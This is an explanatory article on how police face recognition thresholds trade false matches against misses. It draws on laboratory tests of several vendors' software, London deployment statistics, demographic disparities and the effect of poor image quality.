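An agency can estimate p from past cases in which it identified the offender by other means, such as fingerprints or an arrest at the scene. The estimate is the share of those offenders who were already in the gallery. The agency has to leave out cases solved by face recognition, because every offender found that way had to be in the gallery.

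A larger gallery raises both p and F. Suppose the false match rate is one in 40 million and the system recognises 90 per cent of the people it should. With 200,000 faces and a 10 per cent chance that the person is among them, 95 per cent of reported matches are right. With 20 million faces and a 60 per cent chance, the agency finds six times as many people, but only 77 per cent of its matches are right. The larger gallery may be better for investigators, but it is worse for the people whose photographs come up, because each is more likely to have been matched wrongly.

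NIST points out that F is 100 per cent if the agency sets no threshold and always asks for a list of candidates. UK police search the national database in a similar way. POST says the system lists the most similar images, an operator verifies any match, and the result then goes to the investigating officers.

Such systems can get perfect test results and still return mostly wrong names. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested software from NEC, a Japanese company, for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches of some 178,000 police photos, but everyone searched for had a photo in that set. If that were true of only 30 per cent of real searches, the first name would be wrong in the other 70 per cent, even with flawless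 software. If each search returned ten candidates, 3 per cent of the names would be right.

No threshold in the test could have completely separated correct matches from false ones. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653 on NEC's scale. Thirteen correct matches scored lower, typically because of reflections or shadows over the eyes. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well within the normal range for two pictures of one person.

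### The NEC test of live recognition

In live face recognition, the software searches the watchlist for each face the camera picks up and alerts officers if a score reaches the threshold. Nearly all these searches are non-mated, meaning the person is not on the watchlist, so the false positive identification rate has to be extremely low for the alerts to be useful.

Mansfield's main experiment measured that rate for NEC's NeoFace V4, the version that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were then using. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly film extras, with some police cadets, and sent them through the crowd at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Each was to walk past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory later replayed the video through the software to compare faces with about 178,000 custody photos, many more than were on any watchlist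 in use. It ignored matches to members of the public because nobody could establish who they were.

At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised the volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks when their photographs were on the watchlist. Without those photographs, it produced 12 false positives in about 4,000 walks, or 0.3 per cent. Mansfield then scaled this rate down in proportion to watchlist size to estimate the rate for realistic watchlists. The estimate was one false match in about 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000 images, and one in 60,000 for 1,000 images, a size more typical of South Wales.

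These widely quoted figures are forecasts based on only 12 false positives, all from seven people. A different group of volunteers could easily have produced half or double that number. The forecasts also assume that the false positive rate scales in proportion to watchlist size, which NIST says is not true of every algorithm. If NeoFace V4 behaved like the NEC algorithm in NIST's example, the rate for a short watchlist would stay near one in 330. NIST tested a different version, so its result is a reason to check the assumption but doesn't prove it wrong.

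Earlier versions recognised 72 per cent of the people they should have and gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people. Allowing for watchlist size, the false match rate had fallen roughly twentyfold by the later version.

With slightly stricter rules about which faces to process, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 reduced the share of volunteers the software recognised from 85 to 79 per cent. False positives fell from ten to none.

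The National Physical Laboratory has since run the same footage through a rival product from the Israeli company Corsight. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimated that the software would recognise 89 per cent of the people it should at a threshold of 55. At that threshold, with a watchlist of 18,000, it would produce an estimated one false alert per 5,700 people. The false alert rate was based on seven false alerts involving three volunteers.

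Essex Police use this software at the same threshold. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) reports that 22 deployments scanned more than 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, with no false positives. The laboratory's estimate would have predicted about 62 false positives with a watchlist of 18,000. Either Essex used a much shorter watchlist or the estimate was too high. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the force had earlier promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", and the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of NEC's software.

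### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, publishes a line of figures for every deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October 2026, all at a threshold of 0.64 and mostly with watchlists of 17,000 to 18,700 images. Added together, the entries come to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts. That allows two error rates:

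| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per face scanned | 17 ÷ 4.65 million | about 1 in 273,000, or 0.0004 per cent |
| Per alert | 17 ÷ 2,878 | about 1 in 169, or 0.6 per cent |

Police usually quote false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned. For the year to September 2025, the force reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The "false alert rate" column in the deployment record is also calculated this way. This is the right figure for a passer-by who wants to know their risk of being wrongly picked out. It will nearly always be tiny, because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist and most strangers look nothing like anyone on it.

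Critics prefer to measure the share of alerts that are false, because officers act on alerts. An officer who has just received one needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which does not depend on how many people passed without an alert. The two rates can be very different. In Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, the cameras scanned about 3,500 people and produced six alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a false alert rate of 0.028 per cent, as a share of everyone scanned, but 17 per cent of the alerts were false.

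South West Londoner calculated from the deployment records that 87.5 per cent of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts were false in 2020. In 2025 the share was 0.56 per cent. At the current settings, more than 99 per cent of alerts are correct by the force's own count, despite the low base rate, because the false positive rate is even lower.

In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year, and more than 2,100 arrests in total. The force's earlier release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), attributed 962 arrests to the technology between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them arrests of people involved in violence against women and girls.

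The count is approximate because the number of faces is an estimate and a few rows of the 2026 record do not add up. About 50 of the alerts that the force classes as true are also marked "unconfirmed". If all of these were false, the error rate per alert would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent.

A correct alert means only that the person was on the watchlist. About 1,500 arrests followed the 2,878 alerts in the 2026 record, and many of the other alerts ended in no action. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in the previous year were not wanted for arrest. A better threshold would not resolve that objection, because it concerns who is on the watchlist.

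A false alert can affect someone even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. None of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to one. Eight of the ten involved Black people, a disparity the force called statistically insignificant. South West Londoner describes how officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them several identity documents.

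An extremely low error rate per face does not show that a deployment was useful, either. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations and had one false match, a lower rate than the Metropolitan Police's. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests.

The high share of correct alerts in London depends on the threshold. If the software recognises 79 per cent of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.64, as it did in the NPL's test, about one passer-by in 1,300 was on the list. About three alerts in ten would be false at that base rate and NEC's default threshold of 0.60, according to calculations from the NPL's figures. The College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces in England and Wales, suggests a false positive rate below one in 1,000 in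 most situations. If a system just met that standard, about six alerts in ten would be false at the same base rate.

It depends just as much on the short watchlist. Over the nine months, the force's software compared each of millions of faces with about 18,000 images. Those comparisons, more than 80 billion of them, produced 17 known false alerts. If a force ran the same cameras against the 16.5 million records in the Police National Database, and false matches grew in proportion, there would be more than 15,000.

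## Choose the threshold

Whoever sets a threshold decides how many misses to accept in order to avoid one false match. In decision theory, that judgement and the prior odds together determine the lowest likelihood ratio at which the system should report a match. The agency can then use test data to find the score that corresponds to that ratio.

### A rule based on costs

Suppose the software compares a probe with one gallery face, and the probability that both show the same person is q. If the system reports a match, the chance that it is wrong is 1 − q. If it reports nothing, the chance that it has missed the right person is q. Multiplying each chance by the cost of that mistake gives its expected cost. Reporting has the lower expected cost when

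q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false match ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If p is the prior probability that this particular gallery face is the right one, the rule becomes

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false match ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − p) ÷ p

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which suggests treating a false match as ten times as bad as a missed one. With that ratio and a prior probability of 1 in 100, the system should report a match only if the likelihood ratio is above 990. If the prior probability is 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to about 100,000.

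The table converts these thresholds to scores on the invented scale from the earlier calibration example. On that scale, a score of 91 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and every two extra points multiplies the ratio by ten.

| Cost ratio | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 990 | 97 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
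| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99,990 | 101 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 999,900 | 103 |

The last two thresholds exceed 100, the maximum score. With those priors and that weighting of errors, no score would justify reporting a match, and investigators would first need other evidence to narrow the list of candidates.

The rule is simpler for a system whose scores are well-calibrated probabilities. If an agency considers a false match 10 times as bad as a miss, it should report a match whenever the probability exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. A threshold of 99 per cent would suit an agency that considered a false match 99 times as bad. Rekognition's scores are not probabilities, so Amazon's recommended threshold of 99 per cent does not imply any particular view of how bad each error is.

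### Estimating the costs

The cost of a false match depends on what happens after the system reports it. If a trained reviewer looks at every match, then

cost of a false match = cost of the review + chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong match × harm that follows

Suppose a wrongful arrest is 10,000 times as bad as spending a few minutes on a review. If one agency's reviewers wrongly accept one false match in 100, a false match is on average 101 times as bad as the review alone. If a second agency's reviewers accept one in ten, it is 1,001 times as bad. The second agency therefore needs a likelihood ratio about ten times as high, even though both agencies use the same software and consider wrongful arrest equally bad.

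Agencies that choose a low threshold usually rely on this review to keep the harm small. An inspection of British police forces suggests that agencies should not take the review for granted. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries.

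The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false match mainly harms somebody in the gallery, while a miss harms victims and leaves the police with an unsolved case. The police hear about unsolved cases every day but may never learn that a search led them to the wrong person, so an agency that sets its own threshold is likely to give misses too much weight.

The harm from false matches and misses also varies between tasks. Police use face searches to identify missing or dead people as well as suspects. In those cases, a false match can distress a family but is unlikely to lead to anyone being detained, while a miss may leave a vulnerable person unfound. A police force might therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for those searches than for suspect searches.

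Some people will object that a wrongful arrest and an unsolved burglary can't be measured on one scale. An agency can avoid comparing them openly by setting the highest false positive rate it will tolerate and choosing the threshold that finds the most people within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, and the College of Policing's suggested limit of one false positive in 1,000 for live systems fits it. The limit is easy to check, but it still implies a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, and a limit that suits a search with good prior odds may be far too loose for one with poor odds.

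### Why a provider cannot choose for everyone

The correct threshold depends on what a customer will do with a match, how well the customer's reviewers work and how likely the right person is to be in the gallery. A provider knows how its software scores faces but doesn't know these things. Because they differ between customers, no single threshold can be right for every customer, even if they all use the same version of the software on similar pictures.

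Two police forces can both use a cost ratio of 10 and still need very different thresholds. One compares a picture with photographs of the hundred people who had keys to a building, and needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. The other searches 19 million custody photos, with a 30 per cent chance that the offender is among them. Before the search, each photo has about a 1 in 63 million chance of showing the offender, so this force needs a likelihood ratio in the hundreds of millions. If it used the first force's threshold, its search would return many people who were not the offender.

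A provider can still publish the likelihood ratio for each score so that customers can apply the rule themselves. It can also enforce a minimum threshold, set so that no plausible combination of priors and error weights would justify reporting a suspect who scores below it. Many customers will never do the calculation, and a cautious minimum protects the people in their galleries better than a low default does.

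### The test of the Police National Database's software

British police search the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives error rates at five thresholds, which are enough for a rough version of the cost calculation.

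The laboratory reused pictures of 401 volunteers from its 2022 test of NEC's software. The gallery again consisted mostly of custody photos, about 180,000 "filler" images of some 116,000 other people. For these images, the laboratory chose equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men, with about 30,000 images from each of the six groups.

The laboratory ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. Cognitec's scale runs from 0 to 1. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the mated searches and second in two more, and failed to process one image.

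The first three columns of the table show the results with thresholds. The other two apply them to 1,000 imaginary searches in which the person sought has a 30 per cent chance of being in the gallery.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | People missed | Non-mated searches that return a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 per cent | 0.0 per cent | 24 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 8 | 1 |
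| 0.80 | 99.0 per cent | 2.7 per cent | 3 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 per cent | 13.1 per cent | 1 or 2 | 92 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 per cent | 32.6 per cent | fewer than 1 | 228 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 16 or 17 more people and adds one or two false matches. This is worthwhile unless a false match is more than about 12 times as bad as a miss. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds about five more people and adds about 17 false matches, which makes sense only if a miss is at least three or four times as bad as a false match. A threshold of 0.75 makes sense only if a miss is nearly 50 times as bad, so choosing it contradicts an agency's claim that it considers false matches worse than misses.

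A larger gallery changes the choice of threshold, and the national database is more than 100 times the size of the test gallery. If false matches grow in proportion to gallery size, about a fifth of non-mated searches would return a stranger at 0.85. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would find only 16 or 17 more people per 1,000 searches, but about 130 of those searches would return a stranger. The false match rate at 0.90 would probably not be zero either, because a test with 401 volunteers can't rule out a small error rate that would be noticeable in a gallery of 19 million.

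The pictures were also much better than those police often have. The volunteers' faces were large and mostly in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any pictures that came out blurred. Some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats. For 28 images with odd results, the laboratory marked the eyes by hand and ran the search again. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that real probes typically come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The same thresholds could miss many more people in such pictures.

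The Home Office does not give the threshold police were using. It says only that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches for people in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the rate exceeds 99 per cent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, or with no threshold. Forces were running about 25,000 searches a month at the time. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had lobbied against a more accurate setting because it produced fewer potential suspects.

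### How one threshold produces unequal errors

The overall false positive rate of 2.7 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 conceals very large differences between groups:

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | True positives at 0.80 | True positives at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0 per cent | 99.2 per cent | 96.9 per cent |
| Asian men | 5.3 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 99.0 per cent |
| Black women | 9.9 per cent | 99.4 per cent | 90.1 per cent |
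| Black men | 0.4 per cent | 98.9 per cent | 83.0 per cent |
| White women | 0.1 per cent | 98.6 per cent | 92.1 per cent |
| White men | 0.0 per cent | 98.8 per cent | 90.5 per cent |

For women and men combined, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The figure for Black people is misleading because nearly all of those false matches came from searches for women. The rate also varied by age, from 0.1 per cent for volunteers aged 42 and over to between 2.2 and 5.2 per cent for the younger groups.

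Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 15 per cent. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the main gaps between ethnic groups, or the gap between Black women and Black men. If the true rates were equal, a random sample would produce gaps that large less than once in 1,000 tests.

The software applies the same threshold to everyone, but it tends to score pairs of strangers higher in some groups than in others. Suppose strangers' scores form a bell curve in each of two groups, and the second group's curve is centred half a standard deviation higher. At a threshold two standard deviations above the first group's average, 2.3 per cent of strangers' pairs in the first group and 6.7 per cent in the second are false matches, about three times as many. At four standard deviations, the rates are about 32 and 233 per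 million, or seven times as many. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates.

Cognitec's results follow this pattern. Searches for Black women produced about five times as many false positives as searches for white women at a threshold of 0.70, and 12 times as many at 0.75. At 0.80 the ratio was around 100, but the figure for white women at that threshold is based on only about one search.

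An overall error rate also depends on whose faces the tester used to set the threshold. For its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), NIST built a gallery of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40. It set thresholds to give chosen false positive rates for white men, then measured both groups' errors at those thresholds. NIST called its choice of white men arbitrary. A developer that tunes its software mostly on one group's faces makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing.

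The mistakes fall on people in the gallery, and the laboratory estimated who they would be. It weighted the searches to match recent arrests by ethnicity and sex, then recorded who came first when the right person was absent:

| Group | Share of people searched for | Share of wrong first names, no threshold | Share of wrong first names, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 4 per cent |
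| Asian men | 7 per cent | 19 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Black women | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Black men | 9 per cent | 10 per cent | 16 per cent |
| White women | 13 per cent | 16 per cent | 14 per cent |
| White men | 69 per cent | 47 per cent | 29 per cent |

The threshold more than doubled Black women's share of the wrong names, but it still made them less likely to be wrongly named. With the threshold, only 13 per cent of searches returned anybody, so a Black woman's name came first in about one search in 85 instead of one in 25. The threshold removed about 70 per cent of the wrong names that belonged to Black women and more than 90 per cent of those that belonged to white men.

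These shares would differ in the national database, because the test gallery had equal numbers from each group. If the real gallery resembles the arrest figures, it contains far more white men and far fewer Black women, so a search for a white man has many more chances to produce a false match than in the test. This would narrow the gap in error rates per search, but it would not change the chance that two particular Black women falsely match each other.

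### Raising the threshold for everyone

At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec software made no false matches in any group, which is a large benefit for the people in the gallery. But its misses were unequal, as it failed to return 17 per cent of Black men and only 1 per cent of Asian men.

A miss does little direct harm to the person in the probe, who is treated like anyone whose photo isn't in the gallery, but it does matter to the victim of the crime. If offenders and victims often come from the same community, Black victims would be less likely to have their cases solved. Even so, unequal miss rates are easier to defend than an unequal chance of becoming a suspect in a crime one didn't commit.

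A threshold of 0.85 would be a compromise. False positives fell to 1.2 per cent for Black women, 0.4 per cent for Asian men and zero for the other four groups. The laboratory found these differences too small to be statistically significant. The software still found 95.3 per cent of Black men. With a gallery of 19 million, however, there would again be large numbers of false positives, and probably some of the inequality between groups.

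### Setting a threshold for each group

An agency could instead set a different threshold for each group to make the false positive rates similar. The Cognitec results suggest that this would work on good pictures. At a common threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate is 9.9 per cent for Black women and zero for white men. With a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white men, the rates would be 1.2 and 1.6 per cent, and the software would still find 98 per cent of the Black women and 99 per cent of the white men.

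The legal objection is that the police would be treating people differently because of their race. A white man whose photo scored 0.75 could complain that a Black woman with the same score would have been left alone. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids public bodies to treat someone less favourably because of race, and good intentions are no defence to direct discrimination. In the United States, courts accept racial classifications by government only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

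One reply is that a common threshold already treats people unequally. If comparisons of two different Black women often score 0.80 and comparisons of two different white men almost never do, that score is much weaker evidence against a Black woman than against a white man. The decision rule sets the same minimum likelihood ratio for everyone, so if a given score corresponds to different likelihood ratios in different groups, the score thresholds must differ too. British law also permits some proportionate measures to overcome a disadvantage connected with race, and public bodies must consider the effect of their policies on equality. It is uncertain whether a court would accept these arguments for a police search.

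A police force could apply the same rule with a higher prior probability for racial groups that it arrests more often, which would lower the threshold for accusing their members. That would be racial profiling, and it would make the threshold depend on past policing decisions. An agency that adjusts for the strength of the evidence should therefore keep race out of the prior.

Setting a separate threshold for each group also raises practical problems. The person in the probe image is unknown, so someone would have to guess their group from a picture that may be blurred, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. People of mixed heritage might fit none of the categories. The laboratory classed 24 of the test's volunteers as "Mixed and Other", too few to set a reliable threshold for them. Dividing every group by age as well would leave even fewer people for setting each threshold.

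Police could use the group recorded with each gallery photo instead of guessing, since false matches usually involve people of the same group. They could also try the kind of score adjustment that Geradts tried, which needs no racial labels but only partly closed the gaps. The agency would need to test either method on its own pictures.

### Replacing the software

Better software can reduce both kinds of error. The Home Office chose an algorithm from Idemia for its new national face-matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and filler images. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people whose photos were in the database.

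On these pictures, Idemia's scores also separated matches from non-matches completely, unlike Cognitec's and NEC's. Apart from a pair of identical twins, whom the laboratory excluded, no comparison of two different people scored above 3,051, and no correct match scored below 3,981. Any threshold between those values gave no false matches and no misses in any group.

The scores still differed between groups, but at those settings the differences had no effect. They reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold out of the gap. At 7,727, where the software found 95 per cent of people overall, it found 98.3 per cent of Asian men and 90.2 per cent of Black women. At 2,212, false positives were more evenly spread than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate:

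| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Asian women | 3.0 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Asian men | 5.3 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Black women | 9.9 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| Black men | 0.4 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| White women | 0.1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| White men | 0.0 per cent | 1.9 per cent |

It is unclear whether the gap would remain in a gallery of 19 million. In the test, halving Idemia's false positive rate required raising the threshold by roughly 130 to 150 points. If that pattern continued and false matches grew with the gallery, a threshold of around 3,300 would give a false positive rate of about 1 per cent in the national database. That threshold is still below the lowest score for a correct match in the test, so the software might well keep most of its advantage on clear photographs. Poor pictures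 would lower the scores of correct matches, which could also close the gap.

Changing supplier does not guarantee equal treatment either. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic differences persist in NIST's latest tests of software that checks whether a person is who they claim to be.

It is also uncertain whether police now use the Idemia algorithm for national searches. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests in early 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) records that when an MP asked in March 2026 when forces would get the algorithm, the minister, Sarah Jones, referred to the forthcoming police inspection. The inspectors reported in November that the algorithm police were using was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's account does not name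 the software, but the description fits Cognitec's, so the Idemia algorithm had probably not replaced it by the time of the inspection.

When it does, someone will still have to choose its threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will be based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and the police may consider changing them nationally as a matter of operational policy.

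## Test the threshold on the images it will meet

The National Physical Laboratory's test photographs were large and mostly sharp, but police probe images frequently come from low-quality surveillance video, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) points out. NIST similarly cautions that its own low error rates come mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to tune a system and the data it receives in use. In face recognition, the relevant distributions are the scores of same-person pairs and those of different-person pairs. If poorer pictures shift either distribution, the same threshold gives different error rates.

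### How the scores move

Blur and low resolution mainly affect same-person scores. In *Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) used each person's most recent photograph from a research collection of mugshot-style pictures to search the older ones. They repeated the searches with the recent photographs blurred to five levels, or shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28. The right person's score fell steadily as the picture got worse, while the highest score for a stranger hardly changed. NIST has also found that same-person scores fall as blur increases.

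Age has a similar effect, even when both pictures are sharp. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's face recognition tests, describes tests in which a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. The algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose gallery photo had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Adults between 30 and 60 were the easiest to recognise. An agency whose arrest photos go back decades should therefore expect more misses among people it first photographed when they were young.

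A change of population can instead change the scores for pairs of different people. Grother shows results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, pairs born in Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. At those rates, searching a gallery of 10,000 men from one of these groups for another man from the same group who isn't in it would produce an average of 0.4 false matches for the Polish men and more than 6 for the Ghanaian men. A threshold that works well in one city may therefore not work in another with the same cameras but a different population.

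Pose is harder to summarise because the software has improved so much. Passport-style photographs allow the head to turn by only about five degrees, and Grother describes face recognition as reliable only within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, light, sharpness and so on, but that envelope has grown. In 2026 Grother enrolled a personal portrait from 2004 among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Later photographs, including one in full profile, returned the portrait first with a high score, but a few other pictures produced a weak score or no match in the top 50.

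### One threshold on four qualities of picture

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how these shifts affect a fixed threshold. The probes were recent photographs of 2,123 Black men. The galleries held between 2,500 and 12,926 men, with one to four older photographs of each. Some searches included older photographs of the man in the probe and others did not, so the researchers could count both misses and false matches.

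The researchers used the original probes and three degraded versions: one blurred, one shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels (about six pixels between the eyes) and one shrunk to 14 by 14 (about five). Nine galleries and four levels of image quality gave 36 combinations. The software was AdaFace, an open-source system designed to handle poor images.

The researchers set one threshold, 0.495, on clean photographs in a gallery with two pictures of each man. At that setting the software made both kinds of error equally often, about once in 500 searches. They then kept the threshold fixed and changed the pictures. For comparison, they worked out the best possible threshold for each combination, which nobody could do in practice because it requires knowing who is in the gallery. The table gives the results for the gallery on which they set the threshold, and includes a third rule, unanimity, which accepts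 a match only if ten versions of the software all rank the same person first.

| Probe | Rule | Accepted when the person was in the gallery | Accepted when the person was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fixed at 0.495 | 99.8 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Clean | Unanimity | 100 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| 18 by 18 pixels | Fixed at 0.495 | 33.0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 18 by 18 pixels | Retuned to 0.373 | 89.5 per cent | 10.8 per cent |
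| 18 by 18 pixels | Unanimity | 84.2 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Fixed at 0.495 | 0.9 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Retuned to 0.322 | 64.4 per cent | 34.9 per cent |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Unanimity | 33.0 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

Blurred probes gave almost the same results as the 18-by-18 ones. With the fixed threshold, the software went from finding nearly everyone to finding a third of them and then fewer than one in 100. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 99.8 per cent success rate for a setting that would be almost useless on a customer's worst footage.

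The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across the 36 combinations, and nearly all of that variation came from picture quality. Whichever gallery the researchers used, the best threshold was at least 0.455 for clean pictures and at most 0.333 for the worst ones, so no single threshold could suit both.

Retuning the threshold did not make up for the lost image detail, either. At 14 by 14 pixels, even with the ideal threshold, the software accepted a match in about a third of searches for people who weren't in the gallery. When the person was in the gallery and the software accepted a match, it identified the wrong person in 16 to 34 per cent of cases, depending on the gallery.

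With the worst pictures, an accepted match was much weaker evidence that the person was in the gallery. With clean pictures and a threshold of 0.495, the software was about 500 times as likely to accept a match if the person was in the gallery as if they were not (a likelihood ratio of 99.8 ÷ 0.2). With the worst pictures and a threshold of 0.322, it was less than twice as likely (64.4 ÷ 34.9).

### Why misses lead to false matches

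When a high threshold has been set using good pictures, a search is therefore more likely to return nobody as the picture gets worse. If agencies stopped there, they would lose leads but would rarely be led to the wrong person in the gallery.

But for an investigator with an empty list and an unsolved case, the obvious next step is to lower the threshold. Grother's talk illustrates how this might happen with Clearview's software. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, which brings up two people with scores of 43.1 and 42.8 as leads to investigate. The user is most likely to do this when the picture is poor, which is when a score is the weakest evidence of who is in it.

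Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches with pictures as bad as the 14-by-14 ones, and 30 per cent of the people pictured are in its gallery. With a threshold of 0.495, it would get about three names, probably all correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.322 would produce about 437 names, of which between 127 and 162 would be right and roughly 300 would be wrong.

If the agency left the setting at 0.322, perhaps by forgetting to change it back after one difficult case, about a third of non-mated searches with clean photographs would probably return a stranger too, because strangers' scores depend so little on image quality.

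These figures come from small galleries. A police force with millions of photographs needs a stricter threshold to keep false matches equally rare, so its success rate would start to fall at milder blur.

### Studies that find more false matches in poor pictures

Several studies report that blur increases false positives, which seems to contradict this account, but one of them, a 2023 experiment by Bhatta and colleagues, used no threshold. The right person was always in the gallery, and the researchers counted a false positive whenever a stranger ranked first. By that measure, false positive rates for women exceeded 1 per cent at the strongest blur and 10 per cent at the lowest resolution.

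Suppose the right person scores 0.80 on a clean picture and the closest stranger scores 0.40. Blur cuts the right person's score to 0.35 and leaves the stranger's at 0.40. A system that always returns the top candidate now produces a false match, while one with a threshold of 0.495 returns nobody, which is a miss. Readers of any such study therefore have to check whether it applied a threshold. The lineup experiment by Norman and colleagues, in which accuracy also fell as the probe got worse, did not apply one.

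Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, used the fixed threshold that the software's developers recommended. They generated artificial faces and varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time. Each search covered 167 faces, and in about half the searches the person sought was not among them. Misses rose as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common when the picture was close to its original quality. One would expect this if degradation lowers scores. The researchers write in one sentence of their discussion that both kinds of error increase with degradation, but their results don't support that.

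Based on this pattern, the paper warns that false matches are most likely when the picture looks ideal, which is also when investigators are least likely to question them. A gallery of 167 faces is far too small to estimate how often this would happen in a police database, but the effect is in the same direction as in Pangelinan and colleagues' results.

There are exceptions. Cuellar and colleagues found that low contrast or too much brightness could produce many false positives. In an earlier presentation, Grother mentioned that some algorithms give false matches from saturated images, in which bright areas have lost all detail. In a 2026 talk, Grother added that a face of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger, and that false matches as well as misses increase at a fixed threshold when the head is turned.

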